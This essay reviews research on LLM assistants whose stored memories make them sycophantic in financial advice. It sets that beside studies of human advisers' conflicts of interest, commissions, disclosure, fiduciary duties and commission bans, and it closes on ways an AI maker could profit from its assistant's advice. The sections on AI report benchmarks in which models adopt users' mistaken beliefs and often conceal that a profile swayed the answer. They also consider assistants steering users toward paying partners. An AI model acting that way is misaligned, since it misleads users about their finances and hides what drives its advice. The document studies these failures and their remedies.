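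*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest published failure rates. Each test gave a model 4 to 16 notes about an invented user, followed by a question. In 200 cases, the notes included a belief or trait that should not have affected a factual, neutral answer. The median failure rate on these cases across 18 models was 97.8%, and the best model, GPT-5.2, failed 59%.

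These figures come from a stress test and exaggerate how often such failures would occur in ordinary use. To build the cases, the researchers had a model generate notes and questions, scored them by how badly three other models responded, and kept refining the ones that provoked the most failures. Human reviewers then checked that the resulting cases were realistic. Each model also answered every case three times, and a single bad answer counted as failing the case. If the three answers are independent, GPT-5.2's 59% is consistent with a single-answer failure rate anywhere from 26% to 59%. The test shows that stored beliefs can sway nearly every model, but a typical user's notes would not have been selected for that effect.

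Finance had the highest average failure rate of any subject, 98.6%, based on four cases tested on 18 models. That rate would correspond to 71 failures in 72 tests. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that models may conform more readily where the stakes are high, as in financial decisions, but four cases are too few to establish that finance is any worse than identity (96.1%) or professional life (93.1%).

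### Leakage between domains

Another 200 cases in the same benchmark test leakage between domains, in which an irrelevant note about one part of a user's life affects an answer about another. The median model failed 53% of them, and failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. Notes about education and upbringing affected answers about health most often. When the researchers shuffled the notes at random between cases, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so models were responding to particular connections between note and question, not just to extra text.

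If Dana's assistant also knew that she went rock climbing at weekends, leakage might lead it to infer that she could tolerate a fall in her shares. Notes about one person can also leak into answers about another. Pulipaka and colleagues found that applying the user's traits to somebody else was a common failure, occurring in 45% of the relevant tests. An assistant would make that error if it used Dana's taste for risk to advise on her mother's savings.

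### Finding the right note and misusing it

Xiang and colleagues designed their benchmark to test what happens after a memory system finds a relevant note, rather than whether it finds one. They divided the correct use of memory into five tasks. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) later ran the same tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol. For each task, the table gives a version for Dana and the model's accuracy with a simple memory system that retrieves stored passages resembling the question.

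| What the model should do | An example for Dana | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore a memory when the question is factual | Are one company's shares safer than a broad fund? | 74% |
| Keep a memory within its scope | Where should her mother keep her savings? | 92% |
| Follow evidence that conflicts with a memory | Her former employer has just issued a profit warning | 99.7% |
| Choose the current preference over an old one | She liked high risk in 2024 but has since asked for caution | 86% |
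| Use a valid preference to personalise the answer | She wants growth on money she won't need for ten years | 76% |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost always followed evidence it could see, but did much worse when it had to set a memory aside and rely on its own knowledge. Some of those questions are hard even without a memory to set aside. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an older test model, answered 74% of them correctly with no memory, but adding any of seven memory systems cut its score to between 56% and 63%. Dana's belief about her employer's shares is more like these questions than like a conflict with visible evidence, because her linked accounts would show how many shares she has but not how risky they are.

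GPT-5.6 Sol's average score across all five tasks ranged from 47% to 86%, depending on which of five memory systems it used. Choosing the current preference was a particular weakness, with scores as low as 53%. Xiang and colleagues looked at the cause in a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The model answered correctly 53% of the time when the Mem0 system retrieved only the updated preference, but 26% of the time when Mem0 also retrieved the old one. A human broker would keep Dana's earlier preference on file and mark it as superseded. A model that receives both versions may pick the wrong one unless the record clearly marks which is current.

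Even accurate memories can mislead an assistant. In a test set by Ning and colleagues where every memory was accurate and relevant to the question, accuracy fell from 96.0% without memories to 77.3% with them. The model changed 19.4% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and every change followed the memory. Their example is a user who is a cardiologist. An assistant should use that fact to choose its vocabulary, but it shouldn't favour the treatment the user prefers when the patient's test results support a different one. If Dana had spent twenty years at her old company, a note of that would be accurate and would help the assistant talk to her about the business, but those years would not make her a good judge of the share price. Deleting only false memories would not reduce this problem.

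### Stored preferences in financial work

None of these experiments is mainly about money. The closest is *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026), which also comes from Writer and shares two authors with the MIST paper. The researchers used FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' annual and quarterly reports, each with a reference answer. For every question, they had a model invent a user profile that pointed to a different answer, and put that profile in the prompt.

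When biased user profiles were put directly into the prompt, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.83 to 0.24. Both models scored 0.83 when the profiles held irrelevant details, such as how the user likes numbers formatted, so the drop came from what the biased profiles contained. When the models received the biased profiles through a memory lookup instead, the drop was smaller for GPT-5.2 (to 0.79) but still severe for Gemini (to 0.39). According to Pulipaka and colleagues, system prompts extracted by outsiders suggest that consumer assistants usually put notes about the user directly into the prompt, which is the more harmful method.

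Open disagreement reduced most models' accuracy far less. When a user told GPT-5.2 that its answer was wrong and proposed another, its accuracy stayed at 0.87. A developer who tested only for that kind of pressure could conclude that the model was robust.

The models also usually did not mention the profile's influence. GPT-5.2 acknowledged it in 26% of answers and Gemini in 41%. Of GPT-5.2's wrong answers, 76% gave no sign that the profile had influenced them. This might be the worst finding for an adviser, since a client who reads "because you told me these shares were safe" can challenge that assumption.

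There are several reasons not to apply these numbers directly to Dana. The tasks involve extracting figures from company reports, not advising a person, and they have one right answer. The authors work for a company with an interest in selling more reliable AI to businesses. Their results are also inconsistent in places. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, one table gives an accuracy of 0.62 with the biased profile and another 0.45 for what appears to be the same test. The results for Gemini and DeepSeek have similar mismatches on a second benchmark.

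The profiles also give reason to doubt that the models were wrong every time they followed one. One profile states that the user's team calculates a supplier-payment ratio with its own simplified formula. An assistant that uses that formula is arguably doing its job, provided it says so. Another describes an analyst who has reported AI assistants for giving the correct growth rate and who has the authority to reject AI tools, which is closer to a threat than a preference. The study better supports the claim that a profile can change a model's figures without any mention of it.

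### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are at least one generation old. Mao and colleagues later added newer ones, which rely on users' doubtful claims much less. GPT-5.5 running in Hermes-Agent relied on the claim in 70.8% of later sessions, compared with 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol also saved the claim less often, in 20% of runs compared with 59% for GPT-5.5. The newest models from three Chinese developers mostly improved as well.

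Across the four newest models, later answers still relied on a claim more often when the agent had saved it (40.8% of runs) than when it hadn't (16.8%). For their predecessors the figures were 75.9% and 47.3%. The researchers stress that saving now multiplies failures by 2.4, up from 1.6, but the ratio rose mainly because the newer models fail much less often without a saved claim. The gap narrowed slightly, from 29 to 24 percentage points. The tasks mostly concern social dilemmas and everyday preferences, and the study includes no Claude model, so it offers only indirect evidence about how the current finance features behave.

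### Remedies and what they cost

An assistant could avoid memory-induced sycophancy by having no memory, but it would have no record of Dana's $40,000. Any remedy therefore has to be judged on both how much sycophancy and how much useful personalisation it removes.

One approach is to show the model fewer memories or arrange them better. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a filter that admits only notes resembling the question, and a second model that selects the relevant ones. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, kept every note but grouped them under headings such as health, employment and finance. Bensal and colleagues instead changed the memory system, trying a warning that memories may be mistaken, notes that include the chatbot's replies, and a prose summary in place of separate notes. The rows below come from different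 tests, so the figures are comparable only within one study.

| Remedy | Sycophancy | Useful memory |
|---|---|---|
| Strict similarity filter (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Failures fell from 88% to 14% | Failures to use it rose from 20% to 97% |
| Second model selects notes (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Almost unchanged | Failures to use it rose from 19% to 27% |
| Notes grouped by subject (Hannoon and colleagues) | Failures fell from 96.5% to about 95% | Failures to use it fell from 23.3% to 20.7% |
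| Warning in the prompt (Bensal and colleagues) | Fell from 41.0% to 26.5% | Recall fell from 73.6% to 72.6% |
| Chatbot's replies included (Bensal and colleagues) | Fell from 41.0% to 20.3% | Recall rose to 75.2% |
| Summary instead of notes (Bensal and colleagues) | Fell from 41.0% to 12.8% | Recall rose to 75.7% |

Selecting or grouping notes by relevance reduces leakage. The second model cut leakage failures from 50% to 31%, and the best form of grouping cut them by 8.8 points on average. Neither method does much about sycophancy. In Dana's case, her belief about her employer's shares is highly relevant to a question about which shares to sell, and it belongs under the same heading, so a relevance filter would let it through. A filter strict enough to exclude it would probably exclude the $40,000 too.

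The changes to extraction look much better because they reduced sycophancy without harming recall, but they have weaknesses that would matter over years of use. The researchers included the chatbot's replies by relabelling them as messages from the user, and the resulting notes often merged the user's mistake and the chatbot's correction into one confused opinion. The summaries could not reconcile new information with old, so contradictions would build up as Dana's circumstances changed. Recall is also a narrower test than personalisation, because it measures whether the system can find a stored detail, not whether the model uses a preference well.

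A general instruction to be careful with memories does more harm than the warning's small effect on recall suggests. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate, its accuracy on conflicts between memory and evidence rose by 32 points if it could see the full dialogue, but its use of valid preferences fell by 13 to 21 points. Asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered its average accuracy by 10 to 28 points. A client who suspects an answer is wrong and asks this could therefore get a worse one.

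Ning and colleagues propose a more selective method, also called MemAdapter, which controls how the model uses stored notes without changing them. For each retrieved note, a model first generates hypothetical tasks in which the note might come up and identifies where it would mislead. It then writes an instruction for the current question, stating what the note can and can't be used to support. Finally, it drafts an answer and checks that each part rests on an appropriate source. For Dana, the instruction might let her belief about the shares affect how the assistant explains a sale but not which shares it recommends selling.

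On the sycophancy cases from *PersistBench*, this method cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's failure rate from 80% to 53.5% with the simple retrieval system, while failures to use helpful memories rose only from 1% to 2%. None of the four rival methods got below 69.5%. With GPT-5.6 Sol on *MemSyco-Bench*, which several of the same researchers built, average accuracy rose by 3 points with the best memory systems and by 40 with the worst. The use of valid preferences fell by 4 to 9 points with three of the five systems and rose slightly with the other two. The method also adds several steps to every answer, which makes answers slower and more expensive.

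Zhao and colleagues tested three remedies on their financial questions. In the first, another model removed biased material from the prompt, which raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.67 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.24 to 0.61, both still well below their original levels. The second, training a small open model on examples with misleading profiles, had almost no effect. The third attached a reliability score to each source, 0.05 for the user's profile and 0.95 for the company documents. With these scores, Claude Opus 4.5 recovered nearly all its accuracy, rising from 0.55 to 0.83, and GPT-5.2 reached 0.65, but the small GPT-5 Nano didn't improve.

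The researchers could assign those scores because they had written the misleading profiles themselves. They did not measure how the scores would affect a profile that the assistant should follow. A single score for everything Dana says would not help her assistant, because a reliability of 0.05 is about right for her opinion of her employer's shares but far too low for her statement that she needs $40,000.

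Users can also correct the record, but the timing seems to matter. In MIST, if the user accepted the chatbot's correction during the original conversation, the rate at which Mem0's notes misled the model fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. In the experiments by Mao and colleagues, the user took the claim back only after the agent had a chance to save it. With the MiniMax-M3 model in Hermes-Agent, that reduced reliance on the claim in the same domain only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the agent to correct or delete the note itself worked better (30.3%), and telling it to treat all its notes as unverified worked best (27.8%). Treating all notes as unverified would presumably weaken useful ones too, but the researchers did not test this. So if Dana changes her mind about the shares, editing the entry in her list of financial memories may do more than saying so in a new chat.

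Deleting a note has a drawback of its own, because the assistant can no longer recognise the same idea when it returns in different words. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory system that keeps a withdrawn preference, marks it as retracted, and records where each note applies. In one worked case, the retracted entry let the agent recognise and reject three paraphrases of a preference the user had abandoned. Records of this kind could also keep Dana's fact, preference and belief apart:

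- Fact: needs $40,000 by late 2027. Confirm the date and purpose before advising.
- Preference: said in 2024, while employed, that she liked high risk. Has since lost her salary, so ask again.
- Belief: said in 2024 that her employer's shares were safe. Not evidence about the shares. Explain concentration risk if she asks about selling them.

These labels would take little space and would give the model information that extraction now tends to remove. It is unclear whether models would follow them, because in the tests by Xiang and colleagues, models often used the wrong note even when they had the right one.

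## What conflicts of interest do to human financial advice

Human advisers also go along with clients' mistaken beliefs, and some earn more by doing so. An adviser has a conflict of interest when they gain from advice that is worse for the client. The conflict usually comes from a commission, which the maker of a financial product pays to whoever sells it. Clients rarely receive a bill for the commission, and because investments rise and fall for many reasons, a client with poor returns may never suspect it as a cause.

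### Advisers who met trained clients

Judging whether an adviser's recommendation was suitable requires knowing the client's real circumstances. Researchers have therefore sent in auditors, people trained to play a client whose circumstances the researchers chose.

*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017) reports on auditors' visits to life insurance agents in India. The agents sell term insurance, which is cheap and pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, and whole life insurance, which combines cover with savings and pays the agent far more. A customer who bought term insurance and put the rest of the money in a savings product could have the same cover and end up with more savings. Economists call the whole life policy a dominated product because a better alternative exists whatever the customer's preferences. The agents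 overwhelmingly recommended the whole life policy. They seemed to aim for the largest premium, and so the largest commission, and to focus less on how much cover the customer needed.

The auditors also voiced different beliefs about which type of policy was better. Agents tended to go along with even mistaken beliefs. Contradicting a customer risks losing the sale, so an agent on commission has a financial reason to agree.

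For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar arranged nearly 300 visits to Boston-area advisers by auditors posing as clients. Some auditors presented a portfolio that chased recent winners, a habit that generates fees for advisers. Others presented a large block of their employer's shares or a diversified set of low-fee index funds, neither of which earns an adviser much. The advisers encouraged the clients who chased returns. They also pushed actively managed funds, which have higher fees, even on clients who already held the diversified index funds.

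The employer's shares are the closest match to Dana's case. An adviser on commission has a financial reason to persuade her to sell them, and selling would also reduce her risk. Their interests would start to conflict when she asked what to buy with the proceeds. She might reasonably trust the adviser more after good advice about the sale, even though the adviser gave up no income by giving it.

Audits of this kind record what an adviser recommends to a new client, usually at a first meeting. They can't show whether the advice improves once the adviser knows the client better, or whether real clients would follow it.

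### What brokers earn and what they sell

*What Do Consumers' Fund Flows Maximize?* (2013), by Christoffersen, Evans and Musto, examines real purchases using reports that American mutual funds had to file with the SEC twice a year. Many funds sold through brokers charge a load, a percentage of the investment taken at the time of purchase, and pass much of it to the broker. The reports listed the broker's share and distinguished brokers tied to the fund's own company from independent ones. They also recorded new investment separately from withdrawals.

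Funds that paid brokers more of the load, the sales charge investors pay, attracted more new money and then performed worse. Both effects were stronger for independent brokers, who can choose among many companies' funds. Each extra percentage point paid to an independent broker was associated with an annual return about half a percentage point lower.

Brokers can also receive a share of the fund manager's revenue. A typical agreement pays 0.25% of the initial investment, then 0.05% a year for as long as the client stays. These payments also increased sales, but they didn't predict poor performance after the researchers allowed for the load. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that the continuing payments give the broker a stake in the fund's performance, because they shrink if the investment does. If so, the timing of payments matters as well as their size.

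Revenue sharing can narrow which funds clients hear about. Advisers at the brokerage Edward Jones could sell funds from more than 240 companies, yet 95% of its fund sales came from seven "preferred" groups, which had paid the firm $82 million. The case led to a $75 million fine in 2004.

Funds with higher loads may differ from other funds in ways the researchers couldn't observe. *Brokers versus Retail Investors* (Egan, 2019) largely avoids this problem by comparing products that were the same apart from their price. The study covers American reverse convertible bonds from 2008 to 2012. These bonds pay high interest, but if a particular company's share price falls far enough, the investor gets shares back instead of cash. Cheap and expensive versions of the same bond were on sale at the same time, and investors often bought the expensive one. Brokers typically earned twice as much for selling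 it. In a 2014 draft, Egan put the difference in fees at 1.12 percentage points, or $280 on a $25,000 purchase.

Investors could have avoided the expensive version by comparing prices, but finding and comparing these bonds takes effort, which clients usually hire an adviser to avoid. Egan's estimates suggest that the effort of searching causes much of the harm to investors, and that brokers add to it because they have an incentive to steer clients towards the worse product.

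The same pattern appears in variable annuities, which are insurance contracts that invest a person's savings and can later pay a retirement income. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (2022), Egan, Ge and Tang estimate that sales were about four times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'.

Some of these figures may overstate the problem in American mutual funds today. Alpha Architect's *Conflict of Interest in Mutual Fund Sales* (2020) summarises research which found that the link between unusually high loads and poor returns weakened after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank financial reforms in 2010. Funds that paid brokers more still attracted more money, though this effect also weakened around the time the Labor Department proposed a fiduciary rule for retirement advice.

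### The cost of an extra 1% a year

Differences of a percentage point look small beside a 30% fall in the market, but a fee recurs every year. Suppose a client with Dana's $240,000 leaves it all invested for 20 years and earns 5% a year before any extra fee:

$240,000 × 1.05²⁰ ≈ $636,800

An extra annual fee of 1% reduces the return to about 4%:

$240,000 × 1.04²⁰ ≈ $525,900

The fee costs the client $110,900, or 17% of the final sum. The first year's fee is about $2,400, and twenty payments of that size would total $48,000. The rest of the loss arises because the fee grows with the balance and money paid in fees no longer earns a return.

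| Extra annual fee | Value after 20 years | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $636,800 | – |
| 0.25% | $607,100 | $29,600 |
| 1% | $525,900 | $110,900 |
| 1.5% | $477,500 | $159,200 |

The percentage lost depends little on the assumed return. At 7% a year, the extra 1% would cost about $159,000, still 17% of the final sum. Dana would lose less because she needs to spend $40,000 within a year. On the remaining $200,000, she would lose about $92,400 at a 5% return.

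### How common misconduct is

Most of the conduct described so far was legal. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) measured the illegal or disputed part in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, using the records of the more than one million people registered as financial advisers in the United States from 2005 to 2015. They counted events such as settlements with customers, penalties from regulators and dismissals after allegations of wrongdoing.

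About 7% of advisers had a misconduct record, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. Roughly a third of those with a record were repeat offenders. According to a 2016 version of the paper by Egan, Matvos and Seru, past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

Around half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found work in the industry again within a year, so roughly seven in ten of all the offenders were still in the industry a year later. The firms that hired offenders tended to have more misconduct on record already. Misconduct was most common at firms that serve ordinary households, and in counties where people were older, richer and less educated. The researchers think some firms specialise in clients who are unlikely to check an adviser's record, while others use a clean reputation to attract clients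 who do.

Offenders can also move from one regulator's jurisdiction to another's. *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) examines this problem after FINRA adopted rules on brokers with bad records, some of whom can go on selling insurance under state regulators.

The 7% figure doesn't measure how many advisers give biased advice. Most kinds of misconduct reach the record only after a client notices a problem and complains, and a broker who sold the worse of two otherwise identical bonds for twice the fee might have broken no rule at the time. On the other hand, firms sometimes settle weak complaints to avoid the cost of fighting them.

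### Advisers who follow their own bad advice

If conflicts of interest explained all poor advice, advisers would invest their own money differently from their clients'. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero tested this in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021), using records of both groups from two large Canadian firms. *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance?*, CXO Advisory's summary of an earlier draft, gives the sample as 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients between 1999 and 2013.

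The advisers traded often, chased returns, preferred expensive active funds and diversified too little, and they generally advised clients to do the same. After fees, their own portfolios trailed a market benchmark by about 3% a year, much like their clients'. According to the draft's figures, the advisers did slightly worse than their clients before fees.

Advisers continued to hold expensive portfolios after they left the industry, when they could no longer be doing so to make a sales pitch more convincing or to get back some of the commission. Most of these advisers apparently believed what they had told clients. Linnainmaa and colleagues conclude that eliminating conflicts of interest may reduce the cost of advice by less than policymakers hope.

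Advisers' personal views also seem to displace their clients' circumstances. In *Retail Financial Advice*, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014) found that advisers put Canadian clients in similar portfolios whatever their risk preferences or stage of life. The 2017 version used data on 5,920 advisers and 581,044 clients, according to Alpha Architect's *Retail Financial Advice* (2017). Clients' characteristics, including risk tolerance, age, investment horizon, income and financial knowledge, explained about 12% of the differences in how much they held in risky assets. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to about 30%, so the adviser's identity explained more of the differences than all the recorded client characteristics together. An adviser's own portfolio was a good predictor of the client's.

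These clients paid about 2.5% a year, 1.5 percentage points more than the cost of a life-cycle fund, which adjusts its mix of investments automatically as the investor ages. On the assumptions in the table above, that difference would take a quarter of a client's savings over 20 years. Advisers did also raise clients' expected returns by leading them to take more risk. That could help a nervous 35-year-old who keeps everything in cash, but it would harm Dana, who already has too much in shares.

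A duty of loyalty does little to prevent sincere mistakes. It forbids advisers from putting their own interests ahead of the client's, but an adviser who recommends an expensive fund because they believe it will beat the market isn't doing that. They could disclose every payment, switch to a flat fee and still recommend the fund. If they owned the fund themselves, that would look like evidence of good faith.

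The duty of care fits the problem better because it requires a reasonable basis for the advice. But a regulator or court is likely to judge what is reasonable partly by what other advisers do, so an adviser who makes a mistake that most of them share will look competent. Correcting such a mistake takes better training, or rules that address it directly, such as a requirement to compare a recommended fund with a cheap index fund.

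Conflicts of interest may contribute to advisers' mistaken beliefs. A firm that depends on commissions has reason to hire people who admire its products and to reinforce that admiration in training, and anyone who doubts the products is more likely to leave. In 1967 the SEC's chairman, Manuel Cohen, warned that differences in pay might influence a salesman's judgment "even subconsciously". The Canadian evidence counts heavily against deliberate deception as the main explanation for bad advice, but it doesn't rule out this slower effect. If commissions do shape beliefs, removing commissions could improve advice once a new generation of advisers has trained without them.

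### Whether disclosure helps

Telling clients about a conflict of interest is the cheapest remedy, and it leaves them free to choose. But it works only if clients know how much to discount the advice and disclosure doesn't change the advice itself.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked one group of students to guess how much money was in a jar of coins after a brief look from a distance. A second group examined the jar closely and advised them. The guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was high, and the researchers told only some of the guessers about this conflict.

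Advisers who benefited from accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those who benefited from high guesses suggested about $20 when their conflict was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. Guessers discounted the advice more after disclosure, but not enough to offset the inflation. Advisers earned more with disclosure, and guessers earned less.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, gave two reasons for the inflated advice. Advisers expected clients to discount their advice, so they exaggerated to compensate, and they felt freer to give biased advice because the client had been warned. The researchers also found that people discounted biased advice more effectively when they could see it beside unbiased advice. A second opinion may therefore protect a client better than a warning.

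In 2019 Sunita Sah published a direct replication of this work by Cain and colleagues. It found little or no evidence that disclosure made the people receiving advice guess higher, guess less accurately or discount the advice more. That weakens the claim that disclosure harms clients, but it provides no evidence that disclosure protects them.

Other researchers have found that disclosure has benefits, and argue that real advisers face feedback, penalties and professional norms that a student in a laboratory doesn't. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. In medicine, their main subject, bias is usually subtler. The evidence on Canadian advisers suggests that the same is true in finance, where a client who looks for signs of dishonesty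 may find none because the adviser believes the advice.

Disclosure rules can also change what advisers sell. During the Indian study, a new rule required agents to disclose their commission on one type of investment-linked policy. Anagol and colleagues reported in a 2013 version of the paper that agents began recommending other products that also paid high commissions but didn't require disclosure. The agents evidently preferred customers not to see the figure, and customers could still end up with an expensive policy. A disclosure rule would need to cover every close substitute to avoid this.

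### What stricter duties achieved

American states differ in whether their courts treat a broker as a fiduciary, so researchers can compare brokers who sell similar products under different duties. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, made this comparison using individual sales of deferred annuities, contracts that build up savings now and can pay an income later. Fiduciary duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by about 0.25 percentage points a year. If Dana's whole $240,000 earned that much more, she would gain nearly $30,000 over 20 years.

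The duty could produce this improvement in two ways. It might raise every broker's fixed costs, for lawyers and compliance staff, driving some firms out of the market regardless of the quality of their advice. It might also raise the cost of giving bad advice, because clients can sue over it. Opponents of fiduciary rules stress the first effect, and supporters stress the second. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that both mattered. In their simulations, advice kept improving as the duty became stricter, though a simulation can't establish what would happen under a duty stricter than any state has tried.

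A proposed federal duty changed annuity sales before it took effect. In April 2015, the Labor Department proposed treating brokers as fiduciaries when they advised on retirement accounts. Egan, Ge and Tang found that sales of high-expense variable annuities then fell by 52%, as insurers offered more low-expense ones and buyers' choices became more sensitive to cost. Total variable annuity sales fell by 19%, from $32 billion in the first quarter of 2015 to $26 billion a year later, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018.

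The rule may not explain the whole fall, because other things also changed that year. But sales of expensive annuities fell much more than annuity sales overall, as one would expect if firms were preparing for a duty to justify their recommendations. Egan, Ge and Tang estimate, under assumptions they call conservative, that investors were better off on the whole, even though some bought no annuity.

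A doctoral dissertation by Yuan (2025) reports similar effects in municipal bond funds. In states where brokers had a fiduciary duty, they were more likely to replace commissions with a fee based on the client's assets. The expenses of broker-sold funds also fell further in those states, and their returns rose more. The duty made the most difference where investors and employers did least to punish bad conduct.

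Evidence on Regulation Best Interest, the SEC's 2020 rule for brokers, is weaker because it mostly concerns what firms do rather than how clients fare. State securities regulators examined brokerages and found that the firms' offerings of complex, expensive and high-risk products had grown by 11% since the rule took effect, according to InvestmentNews' *State regulators*. When recommending these products, 65% of firms didn't discuss cheaper or less risky ones. Melanie Senter Lubin, the president of the regulators' association, said most firms were operating as they had under the old suitability rule. The trade association SIFMA disputed the results.

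Shaw (2024), writing in the trade magazine Financial Planning, counted 42 enforcement cases under the rule since 2021 in FINRA's data. Seven concerned the summary documents that firms give customers, and the other 35 the best-interest requirement itself. The low count could mean that brokers comply or that regulators seldom look for violations.

Best-interest standards have also spread to insurance. *The Report on the Effectiveness of the SEC's Regulation Best Interest* (2025), from IRI, a trade association for the retirement-income industry, counts 49 American jurisdictions that have adopted them. The association emphasises firms' policies and procedures, which are necessary for better advice but don't show whether clients now hold cheaper products. Nearly five years after the SEC's rule took effect, clients still struggled to find out how revenue sharing affected a recommendation, according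 to Financial Planning's *The lucrative, murky revenue sharing between fund and wealth managers*.

### Commission bans and access to advice

Britain and the Netherlands banned commissions on many investment products from 2013. The Dutch ban followed a scandal over insurance-based investments. Hanzo van Beusekom of the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, said in 2023 that the country had first tried milder measures, such as greater transparency, and that these hadn't worked. Dutch law forbids payments from product makers to advisers but doesn't prescribe how clients should pay for advice.

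Both regulators report that competition between products improved. The FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014) found that companies whose products had paid little or no commission could now compete on more equal terms. Advisers had also become better qualified, partly because the same reforms raised the minimum standard. According to Investment Executive, a Canadian trade newspaper, the consultancy that carried out the study for the FCA concluded that the reforms had reduced advisers' bias towards particular products. But the FCA thought advisers' own charges had probably risen for at least some clients, and it left open whether the total cost of investing had gone up or down.

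The main objection to these bans is that they make advice unaffordable for people with modest savings. A commission is usually a percentage of the sum invested, so large investors help pay for advice to small ones. A fee for the adviser's time removes that subsidy. A $2,000 fee for a financial plan is less than 1% of Dana's $240,000 but 20% of $10,000 in savings. People also dislike paying a visible bill for something that used to seem free.

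The evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that access to advice fell. *Ban on Commission in Financial Services Markets*, from the German think tank cep, argues that many consumers in both countries, especially the less well off, seem to find it harder to get advice. *Consequences of a ban on commission-based financial advice*, ODISSEI's description of a Dutch research project, notes industry reports that fewer households sought advice after the ban. *Evidence Paper on Detrimental Effects of Inducements* (2022), from BETTER FINANCE, a European investors' group that supports bans, counters that three in four Dutch consumers are clients of independent advice firms. Industry bodies and campaigners produced much of this evidence, and a fall in the use of advice after a ban doesn't prove that the ban caused it.

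The effect of losing access to advice depends on what people do instead. Chalmers and Reuter examined a retirement plan for university employees in Oregon that stopped letting members use brokers. Afterwards, the kinds of people most likely to have used a broker chose target-date funds more often. These funds move gradually from shares to bonds as retirement approaches. Brokers' clients had earned lower risk-adjusted returns than they would have in matching portfolios of target-date funds, partly because broker fees averaged 0.9% a year. People who would otherwise have used a broker were therefore probably better off without one.

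Boehm found less benefit from bans in a study of Chilean annuities. Retirees there face a complicated choice that they can't easily reverse. A ban on commissions would spare them biased advice, but some would then choose without any advice. Annuity prices would also rise, because the people still buying would tend to live longer and so cost insurers more. Boehm estimates that these losses would roughly cancel out the gain from removing the bias.

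The Oregon employees had a cheap, sensible fund to fall back on, while the Chilean retirees had no equivalent. For Dana, a target-date fund would be a partial fallback. It could hold the money she won't need for many years, but she would still have to decide how much to withdraw this year and which shares to sell first. If she couldn't afford an adviser's fee, a ban might save her from an expensive fund but still leave her without help on the decision that matters most.

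## How an AI assistant's maker can profit from the advice and the data

A broker on commission knows which sale pays best. A language model has no income, but the company that runs it can still have a conflict of interest. The company trains the model, writes its standing instructions and decides which partners' services it can reach, so it can influence the advice even if none of its staff ever sees a client's question.

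### Five ways to earn from an answer

| Source of money | Who pays | What the assistant would do differently | Documented or only possible | What a user might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral fees and partner products | A lender, card issuer or tax service | Prefer a product that pays over a better one, or over no product | OpenAI has announced partner applications; fees to OpenAI are only possible | The answer leads to one partner's form and omits cheaper choices |
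| Advertising | Advertisers | Nothing, if ads stay separate; otherwise, praise the advertiser in the answer | Ads are documented; influence on answers is only possible | A label on the ad, or an answer that echoes it |
| Ranking of connected services | Firms that want a higher place | List a paying firm first, or show only connected firms | Only possible | The order changes when the user asks for a list sorted by cost |
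| The maker's own financial products | The user, through fees or interest | Prefer the maker's account, fund or loan | Documented for a robo-adviser; only possible for general-purpose assistants | The maker's name on the product |
| Engagement | Subscribers who renew, or advertisers who pay for more views | Encourage frequent checking, or flatter the user | Only possible | Prompts to return that lead to no decision |

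OpenAI's partnership with Intuit comes closest to a human broker's commission. Intuit owns the tax service TurboTax and the comparison site Credit Karma. In its May 2026 announcement, OpenAI described one user who asks for a credit card recommendation, learns their odds of approval and applies, all inside ChatGPT, and another who asks about the tax on a share sale, gets an estimate and books a session with a tax expert. The announcement mentions no fee. But lenders pay Credit Karma when users take up their cards and loans, so an application can earn Credit Karma money whether or not OpenAI gets a share.

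Intuit states that it keeps the customer relationship and handles accuracy and compliance on its own platform. That leaves open who is responsible for the earlier step, when ChatGPT suggests a card. That step matters most for Dana because a lender earns interest and may pay for the referral if she borrows $25,000 on a card, but earns nothing if she sells $25,000 of shares instead. She could test the advice by asking how to pay the bill without any new product.

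Ranking is harder to check. Mills warned that whoever owns the AI layer between customers and financial firms may influence which products people see and in what order. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the models that Choukhmane and colleagues tested often named Vanguard or Fidelity index funds when users hadn't asked for a product. De Silva, one of the researchers, considers those recommendations reasonable but sees a potential conflict of interest. Both firms are famous for cheap index funds, which would explain the answers without any payment, but the answers might look the same if one of the firms started paying.

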